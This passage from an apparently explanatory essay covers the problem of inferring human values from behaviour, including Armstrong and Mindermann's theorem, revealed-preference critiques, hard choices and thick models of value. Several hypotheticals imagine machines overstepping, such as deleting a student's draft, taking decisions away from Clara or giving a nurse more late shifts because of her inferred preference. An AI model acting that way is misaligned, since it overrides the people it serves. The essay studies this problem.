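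Christiano argues that the task is difficult but does not prove it impossible, and a reader more optimistic about psychology could reasonably disagree with him. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is harder to dismiss, although it covers less than people sometimes think.

### Any reward function will do

Clara eats a large slice of cake at a party and says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't. The ordinary explanation is that she cares somewhat more about her health than about cake, but overrates immediate pleasure when a plate is in front of her. In the notation of the first section, this explanation consists of a reward function R and a planner p, and it fits Clara's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any planner and reward function that meet this condition a compatible pair.

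Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Clara might want health, cake, or even an end to birthdays, and for each of these values, some planner would have her eat the cake and complain about it afterwards. More observation won't help, because the observer here already knows what Clara would do in every situation. Locking the kitchen told us something about the woman who always walked there because we knew how she planned but not what she would do next.

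The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. It resembles the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no learning method beats any other if we assume nothing about the problem. The usual way around those theorems is to assume that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones, as scientists do when they draw a smooth curve through their measurements. Most of the paper is about why this assumption doesn't exclude the planner in the proof, even though the planner looks contrived.

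### Three strange explanations of a slice of cake

The paper builds three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy. The pairs for Clara are below, with the ordinary explanation at the top for comparison.

| Explanation | What Clara wants | How she chooses | How a machine would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mainly health, and some cake | Overrates immediate pleasure | Put the cake out of sight |
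| Indifferent planner | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows her policy regardless of the scores | It makes no difference |
| Perfect maximiser | To eat the cake and then regret it: each scores 1, and any alternative scores 0 | Always takes the highest score | Serve the cake and ask about it next morning |
| Perfect minimiser | To avoid both: each scores −1, and any alternative scores 0 | Always takes the lowest score | Get her to do anything except what she does |

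All four explanations predict Clara's behaviour exactly. People sometimes offer the perfect maximiser explanation as a cynical joke, saying that she must have wanted to feel bad about eating the cake or she wouldn't have eaten it. Her behaviour can't refute this explanation, because whatever she does next counts as something else she wanted.

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

The paper compares the simplicity of explanations using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. As an invented example, the shortest program for Clara's whole policy might be 1,000,000 bits long.

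We can produce the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be much shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise we would have a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. We can build a degenerate pair by adding a line to the policy's program, such as "do this whatever the reward" or "score 1 for doing this and 0 otherwise". If the extra line also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair is about 1,000,100 bits long. The degenerate pairs are therefore within about 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation, whatever that is.

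A second argument reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward in the ordinary explanation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. Running −p on −R flips the sign twice, which gives p(R), which is π. So if "Clara wants health and has a weakness for cake" fits her policy, then so does "Clara wants ill health and is bad at getting it, in exactly the mirror-image way", which adds only two minus signs to the first explanation.

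It would be odd to decide whether Clara wants to be healthy on the basis of two minus signs, even though a strict simplicity rule favours the shorter program when the difference is only a few bits. Those few bits may not even favour the right answer, because "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long in most programming languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result has a weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" means the ordinary explanation of Clara and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The theorem would be false in that language, much as "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler statement in a language with the wrong colour words. However, designing a language to favour the right explanation would require already knowing which explanation is right.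 To exclude such languages, they restrict their results to "reasonable" ones, in which a few basic operations, such as negating a function or picking the largest number from a list, have short programs. Which languages count as reasonable in general is an open problem.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy. Neither does requiring a simple reward function, because the indifferent planner's is zero everywhere. If we require a simple planner instead, the perfect maximiser and minimiser easily qualify. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but an explanation that treats Clara as an indifferent planner on some occasions and a perfect maximiser on others could also meet that condition.

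### How wrong a machine could be

Armstrong and Mindermann show that playing safe achieves little for a machine that has to act without knowing Clara's reward function. They use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn and the reward that the machine's policy earns. For any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

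The reason is that every reward function has an opposite, which reverses its ranking of policies. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The machine's policy falls somewhere between those two. If it is nearer the worst, its regret under R is at least half of the maximum. If it is nearer the best, its regret under −R is at least half of the maximum.

Suppose the machine can fill Clara's house with cake, remove all of it, or leave one slice, and that a houseful is worth 1 to her, one slice 0 and no cake −1. Filling the house gives a regret of 0 if these are her values and 2, the worst possible, if they are the opposite. Leaving one slice gives a regret of 1 in both cases, and no other choice can guarantee less.

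This bound applies to a machine that must consider every reward function and can assume nothing about which is correct. Few people would design a machine that way. If the machine could give even modest odds that Clara prefers health to illness, it would do much better on average.

If Clara falls short of her own reward function, a machine that maximises it gains by taking decisions away from her, even when it has inferred the ordinary explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note this problem and add that their framework cannot yet express the idea that she has a right to make her own mistakes.

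### What is proved and what is conjectured

The paper proves the regret bound and the theorem about compatible pairs outright. It also proves that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation, and that a reward function and its negative are about equally complex, but only for languages that are reasonable in the paper's sense.

The remaining step is a conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but can't prove it, because a proof would require a formal definition of an acceptable explanation, and anyone who had one would be close to solving the problem. An acceptable explanation of Clara has to contain a lot of detail about her biases. For example, it has to include how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than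 for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates people's goals from their errors without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the theorems. They show that the acceptable explanation is complex, but not that it is much more complex than Clara's policy, which is complex too. Perhaps her brain contains something like a set of goals and a flawed procedure for pursuing them. Then the shortest program for her behaviour might work by running that procedure on those goals, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include a program for her behaviour, would be slightly longer than the true pair. The history of failed attempts isn't decisive either. Physicists haven't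 finished finding the laws of nature, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to them.

Armstrong answers that an acceptable explanation also implies how irrational Clara is in every situation, and nobody knows a simple way to compute that from her behaviour. This seems plausible but not conclusive. If the conjecture is false, favouring simple explanations would work better than the paper suggests, though the minus signs would still be a problem.

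### People read each other anyway

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of IRL, has questioned whether the result matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he had been trying to lose. Armstrong agrees in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, but points out that he has sometimes beaten his young daughter at chess while trying to lose without making it obvious, so this kind of explanation is occasionally correct. We tell the cases apart by context, such as whether the prize is $700,000 or Monopoly money, and a machine has to be given the meaning of that context or learn it.

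The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, which are the normative assumptions of the first section. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these come from an evolved ability to understand others by treating them as similar to ourselves, which we use both to predict what people will do and to judge what they want. This ability makes the ordinary explanation of Clara feel simple, but an observer without it might find it simpler to treat her as fully rational. In Armstrong's view, even a machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that humans are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong".

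This goes further than the theorem. Veedrac, a commenter on the essay, objected by comparing preferences to temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scheme is much simpler. It doesn't follow that there is no fact about which of two cups of tea is hotter. In the same way, someone may really prefer a happy life to one of agony, even though we could write that preference with either sign. Armstrong replied that an outside observer without human empathy would not attribute any particular set of preferences to us.

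The objection matters because it separates the proved claim that an observer can't infer Clara's values from her behaviour from the unproved claim that she has no values until someone interprets her.

Some of what people share may also be ordinary knowledge rather than anything normative. We know without watching Clara that she has a brain like ours and that it evolved by natural selection, and both facts make a secret desire for ill health unlikely. But we can't use them to decide whether her pleasure at the party or her complaint in the morning should count for more, and people's instincts differ on that question.

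### Learning the biases from data

Perhaps a machine could learn human biases even if nobody can list them all. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that wrongly attributed this behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

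The researchers simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers then used a neural network to learn how the agents planned and what their rewards were, and measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the network's estimate of the rewards.

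They had to give the network some help, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In one version they first gave it 7,000 examples that included the agents' rewards, and it then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In the other they gave it no rewards, but it started out imitating a perfect planner and adjusted from there.

| What the network assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all agents |
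|---|---|
| Learned the biases, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisily rational agents | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect agents | 67.0% |
| Learned the biases with neither kind of help | About 0% |

Learning the biases helped, but without known rewards or a starting point near rationality (the last row), the network couldn't tell an agent seeking a reward from one avoiding it. This result is the most relevant to the theorem, because both forms of help are mild normative assumptions. The first is that we know what people want in some situations, and the second is that people are usually close to rational.

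Shah and colleagues are cautious about the gain, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the agent was perfect, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned one recovered about 87%. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning. Their averages favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, since the exact model recovered only 71.9% across all the agents and must have done badly on some of them. These were simulated agents on simple grids, each with one consistent bias. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would make those biases much harder to learn.

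Later work on training AI systems from human ratings still relies on such assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, start from the premise that any such method assumes some model of how people form preferences. They test whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what the person giving feedback believes the AI system did, and work out when this removes the ambiguity about that person's values. Consistent with the theorem, both approaches add assumptions or change the evidence.

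### Looking inside

The theorem treats Clara as a black box, so evidence about how she reaches her decisions might rule out some explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards.

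Alice's call fits both explanations, but the procedure behind it is different in each. In one, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above a half. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below a half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know which explanation was right, provided they could tell which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob. Those parts are easy to identify in a program with helpfully named variables, but very hard to identify in a brain.

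Even when we can read an agent's complete procedure, we may not be able to tell what it values. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing another. We know everything about how this agent works, but three descriptions still fit: it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, it wanted to press the second all along and the switch lets it do so, or the switch changes what it enjoys.

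Evidence about an agent's internal workings weakens the worry that finding complex human values requires equally complex assumptions. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a short program that searches an agent's code for a component that scores situations and another that chooses actions by those scores. If it finds them, it reports the scores as the agent's reward function. The program stays short however complicated the scores are. It would find nothing in a human brain, because brains aren't organised so neatly, but a rule designed for brains might also be much shorter than the values it finds.

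### Asking a language model

Language models offer an easier source of assumptions. Armstrong's statement of this argument is the best, because he accepts the theorem and looks for the assumptions it requires. People constantly write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on their writing also learns their normative assumptions. He tried this on GPT-3, an early model. When the prompt said that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When he made the same move against a young daughter he was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Matthew Barnett discusses a broader version of the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Some earlier writing on AI safety suggested that machines would struggle with common sense, like a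 genie who is asked to get your mother out of a building and throws her from it. Language models turned out to understand such requests fairly easily.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thought that programmers would have to write out human assumptions by hand, but it helps less in deciding which assumptions to use. A model that predicts Clara's words perfectly is a version of Christiano's table that covers only speech. It will predict that she says "life's short" at the party and "I wish I hadn't" in the morning, but that doesn't show which is the mistake. We could ask the model what most people would conclude, but trusting the majority is a further normative assumption.

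People's views about rationality also shift when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, who gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A model that has learned how people talk about rationality has also learned these disagreements.

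One reader of *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* repeated the tests and found that the sensible answers came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, while the original version gave creative but unhelpful ones. If so, OpenAI had already selected some of the normative assumptions through its choice of raters and instructions. Armstrong himself adds that a machine might handle the word "flourishing" well in conversation and still apply it wrongly when it acts, or in situations that nobody has written about.

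None of this matters much in cases like Kasparov's, where nearly everyone agrees and a language model is probably a good enough judge of what someone wants. The difficulty remains when people disagree with one another or with themselves.

### Building values from explicit assumptions

Despite this argument, Armstrong proposes to state the normative assumptions openly and build a person's values from them. Regret, in the everyday sense, is an obvious place to start with Clara. In *Normative assumptions*, he imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, she prefers the sword.

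That still doesn't show that she is rational. She may want the sword, want to lie about it, and be very bad at lying. But if she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, this explanation requires her to be competent at getting things and incompetent at talking about them. That is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it. The assumption has limits, since people also politely say they are delighted with presents they don't like. And a machine designed only to minimise Clara's regret might prevent her from ever feeling any.

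Armstrong's larger plan starts from what he calls partial preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, describes these as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to how the person pictured the situation. The plan sorts partial preferences into levels, because people also have preferences about their preferences, and combines them into a single utility function.

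*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) contains an early version of the arithmetic. Someone likes bacon and wants to stay slim. A machine uses several kinds of evidence to estimate how strongly she holds each value, including how often she gives in, whether she feels ashamed afterwards, and whether she takes steps to avoid temptation. It then multiplies each reward by the strength of the values that endorse it, and adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bacon gets a weight of 0.4 and slimness 0.6. Eating bacon every day satisfies only the first value and scores 0.4, while never eating it scores 0.6. If eating it only at weekends gives her 60% of the pleasure and keeps her 80% as slim, that scores 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72, so the machine recommends eating bacon only at weekends.

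Values about values adjust the weights. If she thinks short-term desires matter less, bacon counts for less. If she decides she doesn't care about being slim, the weight on slimness can fall to zero but not below it, because that is different from wanting to be fat.

Some of her values don't exist yet. She may never have thought about liposuction, for example. Armstrong supposes that she would oppose it if she first heard of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, and accept it if she first heard of it as a way for efficient people to save effort. He proposes averaging over the views she might come to hold, counting only futures in which she has thought about the question and nobody has unduly influenced her. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that a machine predicts the result of her reflection before she has done it.

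Armstrong aims for a method that is adequate rather than elegant, and he admits that many of its details are arbitrary. Some people would reject any list of their values simply because a machine produced it, and he isn't sure what to do about them. He considers defining undue influence a critical problem, and he hasn't solved it yet. Advertisements, friends and philosophy courses all change what people want, and the method can't assign a weight to liposuction until someone decides which of these influences are undue.

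## The objection that choices are not values

Several philosophers and economists argue that even if we solved all these problems and could infer a person's preferences exactly from her choices, we still wouldn't know what she values. An accurate list of preferences can leave out the reasons and circumstances behind her choices. People choose out of politeness or duty as well as desire, and they choose on false information. Sometimes they have to choose although neither option seems better to them.

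### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned whether choices must be consistent with one another, using the example of a guest who is offered a basket of fruit. She takes an apple if there are two, but politely takes nothing if there is only one. Call taking nothing x, taking one particular apple y, and taking the other apple z. When the guest can choose x, y or z, she picks y, which reveals that she prefers y to x. When she can choose only x or y, she picks x, which reveals the opposite. By leaving the last apple for somebody else, she has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference.

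Luce and Raiffa, two decision theorists, described a similar case in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He thinks a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a cook he can trust with a steak. His choices follow the same pattern as the guest's, but he is inferring something about the cook from the menu, while she is being polite. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

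The usual reply is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the guest never reversed a preference. This makes her choices consistent with the axiom, but the observer has to know that the number of apples matters to her and the colour of the basket doesn't. If every difference counted, nobody could be inconsistent, because the shopper who contradicted herself over coffee and tea might like different drinks in different weeks. So the observer must already know something about what the guest cares about to infer her values from her choices.

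Sen had made a broader criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If you try to stop someone being tortured because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they know is worse for themselves, so their choices don't show what is good for them. Sen wanted to replace the single preference ranking with a structure that includes rankings of rankings. A person could then have one ranking for her own interests, another for her principles, and a view about which she should act on. Her choice shows which ranking she acted on, but not which one she thinks she should act on.

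Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, agrees that preferences can't sensibly be defined by expected benefit to oneself. He proposes instead that a preference, as economists use the term, ranks options by everything the person considers relevant, including her moral commitments. On this view, a nurse who stays after her shift because nobody else will cover the ward prefers to stay. This usage seems reasonable, and it is good enough for predicting what she will do. But it would be a serious mistake for a scheduling system to give her more late shifts because she "prefers" them, since she stayed to keep the ward covered.

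### Wine, poison and wasabi

In *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, the economist David Friedman imagines that you see A slip cyanide into B's wine while B is looking away. You ask B whether he wants to drink what is in the glass, and he says yes. Nobody would conclude that drinking it is good for him, or that he prefers poison.

Hausman has long argued that this problem is general. An observer can infer a preference from a choice only if they know what the chooser believes, and by assuming suitable beliefs they can reconcile any choice with any preference. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with beliefs in place of the planner, but the problem applies even to people who reason perfectly.

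Even if people reasoned perfectly, their choices would not reveal all their values, because they also have preferences about things they never get to choose, as with the scorpion in the bedroom. In an extreme case, a woman avoids a painful death whenever she has the choice. Strictly speaking, she might still most like someone to impose a painful death on her without asking. We are right to dismiss this possibility, but we do so because of what we know about people in general, not because of her choices.

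The best recent defence of revealed preference theory is the philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but argues that they need it only to describe the options. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. On Thoma's approach, economists can record that Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and "preference" can remain a summary of patterns in choice. They can then avoid taking sides in disputes about psychology, and can apply the same theory to agents who make decisions in very different ways.

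Beck replies that economists could have these advantages without identifying preferences with choices. They could treat a preference as whatever internal state plays a certain role in producing behaviour, and leave its workings to psychologists. This would also let them say that someone ordered the vegetarian dish because she preferred it. If her preference is just her pattern of choosing, that explanation means only that she chose the dish because she chose it.

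Even if Thoma is right about economics, her defence doesn't extend to inferring values, and she doesn't claim that it does. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) recommends ascribing preferences only to capture how people choose in the context of interest, and then asking separately which mental states best explain the pattern. She expects the explanation to involve particular aspects of an option more often than an overall judgement of it. One of her examples is a woman who drinks coffee on most mornings because she likes the taste, but has tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. The pattern is enough for a café owner deciding how much coffee to buy. But somebody who wants to know what she values has to explain the pattern, because it doesn't show her taste for coffee and her wish to stay calm separately.

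### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists know that people choose inconsistently, but many still want to use choices to judge what would make people better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to do this. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a person's choice between two options changes with circumstances that aren't part of the options, such as the order of a menu or the time of day, the method leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel call these circumstances ancillary conditions.

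Suppose the phone user can go to sleep at eleven, scroll until two, or scroll all night. When she plans her evening at nine, she chooses to sleep at eleven, but once in bed she chooses to scroll until two. She never chooses to scroll all night. The method ranks both of the other options above scrolling all night. This is correct but not very useful, because it doesn't rank sleeping at eleven against scrolling until two, which is the only choice she finds difficult.

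Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard suspect choices, such as those made while misunderstanding the options. If we discard the choices she made in bed, we conclude that she prefers to sleep at eleven, but if we discard her plans, we conclude that she prefers to scroll until two. Edelman and colleagues object that such exclusions rely on judgements from outside the theory of preference, because the theory doesn't specify which conditions are ancillary. The apples raise the same difficulty. If we treat the number of apples in the basket as an ancillary condition, we find that the guest has no ranking between an apple and nothing, and we miss her good manners.

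Other economists try to correct choices as well as discard them. Healthcare Economist (2008) summarises suggestions by Beshears and co-authors, who point out that marketing influences a great deal of behaviour. One suggestion is to build a model that includes people's decision-making errors, fit it to data, and use "normative axioms" to convert the estimated preferences into the ones that should count. For example, the co-authors think the only easily defended reason to give the future less weight is that we might die before it arrives. Another suggestion is to make people state a choice without a default, as when an employer gives new staff a blank pension form.

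In 2016 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised this approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to remove the effects of the shell and recover what the inner agent wants. But no one has observed the inner agent, and psychology doesn't explain how it could form consistent preferences. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. Purification assumes that he has a true preference between them that doesn't depend on the display. Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine that he could reason perfectly. He might still feel like cake when he sees the cake first, without making any error of logic.

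This is a good objection to purifying the cafeteria choice, but it doesn't apply to every correction. B would put down the wine as soon as someone told him about the cyanide. He is wrong about what is in the glass, so we can identify his mistake without imagining a rational agent inside him. The man in the cafeteria isn't wrong about anything, and telling him where the cake was might not change his mind. The phone user is in between. On the nights when she loses track of time, telling her the time might be enough, but on the others she already knows it is two in the morning.

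Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model called resource rationality, in which many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save us from planning everything afresh. They hope that looking for explanations on which people are roughly sensible will narrow the possible explanations of behaviour better than looking for simple ones. An observer using this model would give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer, and would link their preferences to what they would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed. This inner agent is more believable because it gets tired and takes short cuts. But it is a normative assumption that longer thought brings us closer to what we value, and a person who trusts her first impressions would reject it.

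### When neither option is better

During the Second World War, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depended on him. The student found neither option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this story to explain incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

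The standard test for indifference is to improve one option slightly. If the student were indifferent between fighting and staying, anything that made his service in the Free French a little more useful would lead him to choose fighting. It wouldn't, so he isn't indifferent, but he doesn't prefer either option. Standard revealed preference theory rules this out because it assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

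The student had to do something, however. If he stayed at home, an observer would record that he preferred his mother to his country. The record would look the same if he had tossed a coin, been indifferent, or thought that one option was much better but couldn't tell which.

Repeated choices are weak evidence of small differences in value. Suppose a noisily rational person is indifferent between two jobs and picks each of them half the time. If we raise the value of the first job by 0.1, with β equal to 1, she should pick it about 52.5% of the time. We would need roughly 1,500 choices to be confident that this wasn't still 50%, whereas Sartre's student made only one.

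A larger improvement would be easier to detect. If she nearly always took the improved job over the original, but still split evenly between the improved job and the other one, that would be evidence that she isn't indifferent, but she might still not know which job is better. Someone who suspects that one job is far better, but doesn't know which, has no reason to let a modest rise in pay decide the matter. A person facing a hard choice may also adopt a rule just to get it over with, such as always taking the job with the rise, and her choices would then look exactly like those of someone who had been indifferent all along.

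Some philosophers think every hard choice is hard only because the chooser is ignorant of something. Wang disagrees, arguing that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could foresee exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Most people, including most philosophers in this field, share this intuition, but it is about the student's reasons, and no record of his choices could confirm it. There is some evidence that ordinary people have gaps in their preferences, including experiments from 2019 and 2023 cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

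Many hard choices don't matter much. Wang finds it hard to choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and is content to pick arbitrarily. But machines now make decisions with serious trade-offs. The software in a self-driving car typically adds up scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, using weights that engineers have tuned, and takes the path with the best total. The weights settle every choice. Methods that infer a person's value weights from her behaviour assume that her choices work the same way, so they would give a definite number for how much the student's mother matters to him relative to his country.

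One alternative is to leave the weights out and list only the options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared them on total deaths, regional differences in access and other outcomes. It eliminated the policies that did worse all round and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But such a list doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, since you would have to give up the cake to prevent the Holocaust. So could two options between which someone is indifferent.

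Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several notations that would let a machine represent gaps, including utility functions that give each option a range of values instead of a single number. The machine would still need evidence of where a person's gaps are, and the simplest way to get it is to ask her. But her answer may become outdated. Wang and the philosopher Ruth Chang both hold that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a new preference. If the student did this, his choice would be good evidence of what he valued afterwards but poor evidence of what he valued when he went to see Sartre.

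### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to preference being a thin concept, since a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then acts. Someone torn between a promised dinner and an urgent deadline would first judge both options by loyalty and by professional duty. If she can't weigh those judgements against each other, the model leaves open which option she prefers.

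A reward function based only on the present situation can't easily represent the desire to keep a promise, because whether dinner on Friday keeps a promise depends on what she said on Monday. Programmers can add the promise to the description of the situation, but only if they already know that promises matter.

The paper's larger proposal is to stop treating a person's preferences as the target. It accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But it argues that a general assistant that works with someone for years should follow the norms of its social role, as a good human assistant would, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good assistant might remind the phone user of the time once, at eleven, and then leave her alone, and it wouldn't need to know whether she values sleep more than scrolling.

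This removes part of the inference problem, which is an advantage over the other proposals, but the machine still has to learn the norms from what people say and do. Some people would find a single reminder helpful, and others would find it intrusive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that decisions alone may carry too little information about our evaluative concepts. Like Armstrong, they suggest drawing on language models, though within a more structured model of how people think. The machine would then be interpreting what people write about good assistants rather than what they do with their phones.

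### What people attend to when they choose

Edelman and colleagues want to describe values more richly, using what they call thick models of value. These models limit what can count as a value, somewhat as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without specifying which values anyone should hold. They should help a machine distinguish love or responsibility from a passing fad or an addiction.

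Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, who had a language model interview people about difficult cases. One case was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asking for preferences might produce a ranking of the advice she could get, and asking for principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The interviewer instead asked people what they would pay attention to when deciding how to answer her, such as whether the words were kind or supportive. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental".

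This would help with several of the cases above. The guest attends to whether anyone else might want the apple, and the diner to whether the cook is any good, so an interviewer could quickly tell them apart. Edelman and colleagues also make a good argument that nobody can avoid having some theory of value. There are infinitely many comparisons you could ask a person to make. To find out whether she values integrity, you have to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, and you would choose those questions only if you already had some idea of what integrity is.

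But the argument also applies to their own approach. Someone has to decide that acquiring wealth is only a means to other ends and that kindness is part of living well, and a miser might disagree. This is the same kind of outside judgement they found in the economists' ancillary conditions, although they make it more openly.

The interviews also bring back the problem of interpretation, because people don't always know what they attend to, and some will name whatever sounds best. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that when values come out of long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a person would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and the person accepted. They raise this against methods that store values as plain text, but it could also apply to interviews conducted by a language model. They also acknowledge that work on thick models is still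 mostly theoretical.

### Values in communities, and aspirations

Smart and colleagues think researchers should look to anthropology and social philosophy, which study values as part of the life of a community. Of the alignment papers they surveyed, 87% use some form of utility maximisation and 91% don't identify whose values they mean. They classed the descriptions of values in 66% of the papers as thin and in only 3% as thick, but these two figures are unreliable because pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper's account was thin or thick just 53% of the time. This disagreement also raises a doubt about their proposal. If trained researchers with a shared list of questions can't agree on whether a published paper describes values thickly, they may find it at least as hard to agree on what a community values from watching how its members live.

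Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the aim of reproducing people's values. They argue that AI should serve people's aspirations instead of the preferences their behaviour reveals, and they attribute late-night video watching to systems built to exploit momentary choices. They also object to following some values that people hold sincerely. By one estimate they cite, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and they don't want an AI system to endorse this even where most people do. They propose a fixed minimum standard with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. Above that minimum, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give to family or to economic growth.

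They defend these four standards by arguing that each can be judged by something other than popular opinion. We can test a system's accuracy against the facts, and its honesty against its own internal estimates of what is true. These two tests require little inference about anyone's values, and a machine that passed both would at least tell the phone user the truth about what her late nights are doing to her.

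On competence, however, Kazeev and Phan want to judge advice by its results, not by whether the user liked it, and they say the user's goal determines which results count. The goal of a business plan is usually clear enough. For the phone user, the system would have to know whether her goal is to be rested in the morning or to have a few hours to herself at night. Kazeev and Phan might answer that the system should go by her aspirations, and she does say she wants to sleep earlier. But people also profess aspirations they have no wish to live up to, and there is no way to determine from her words or her scrolling whether this is one of them.

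## Learning moral principles from many judgements

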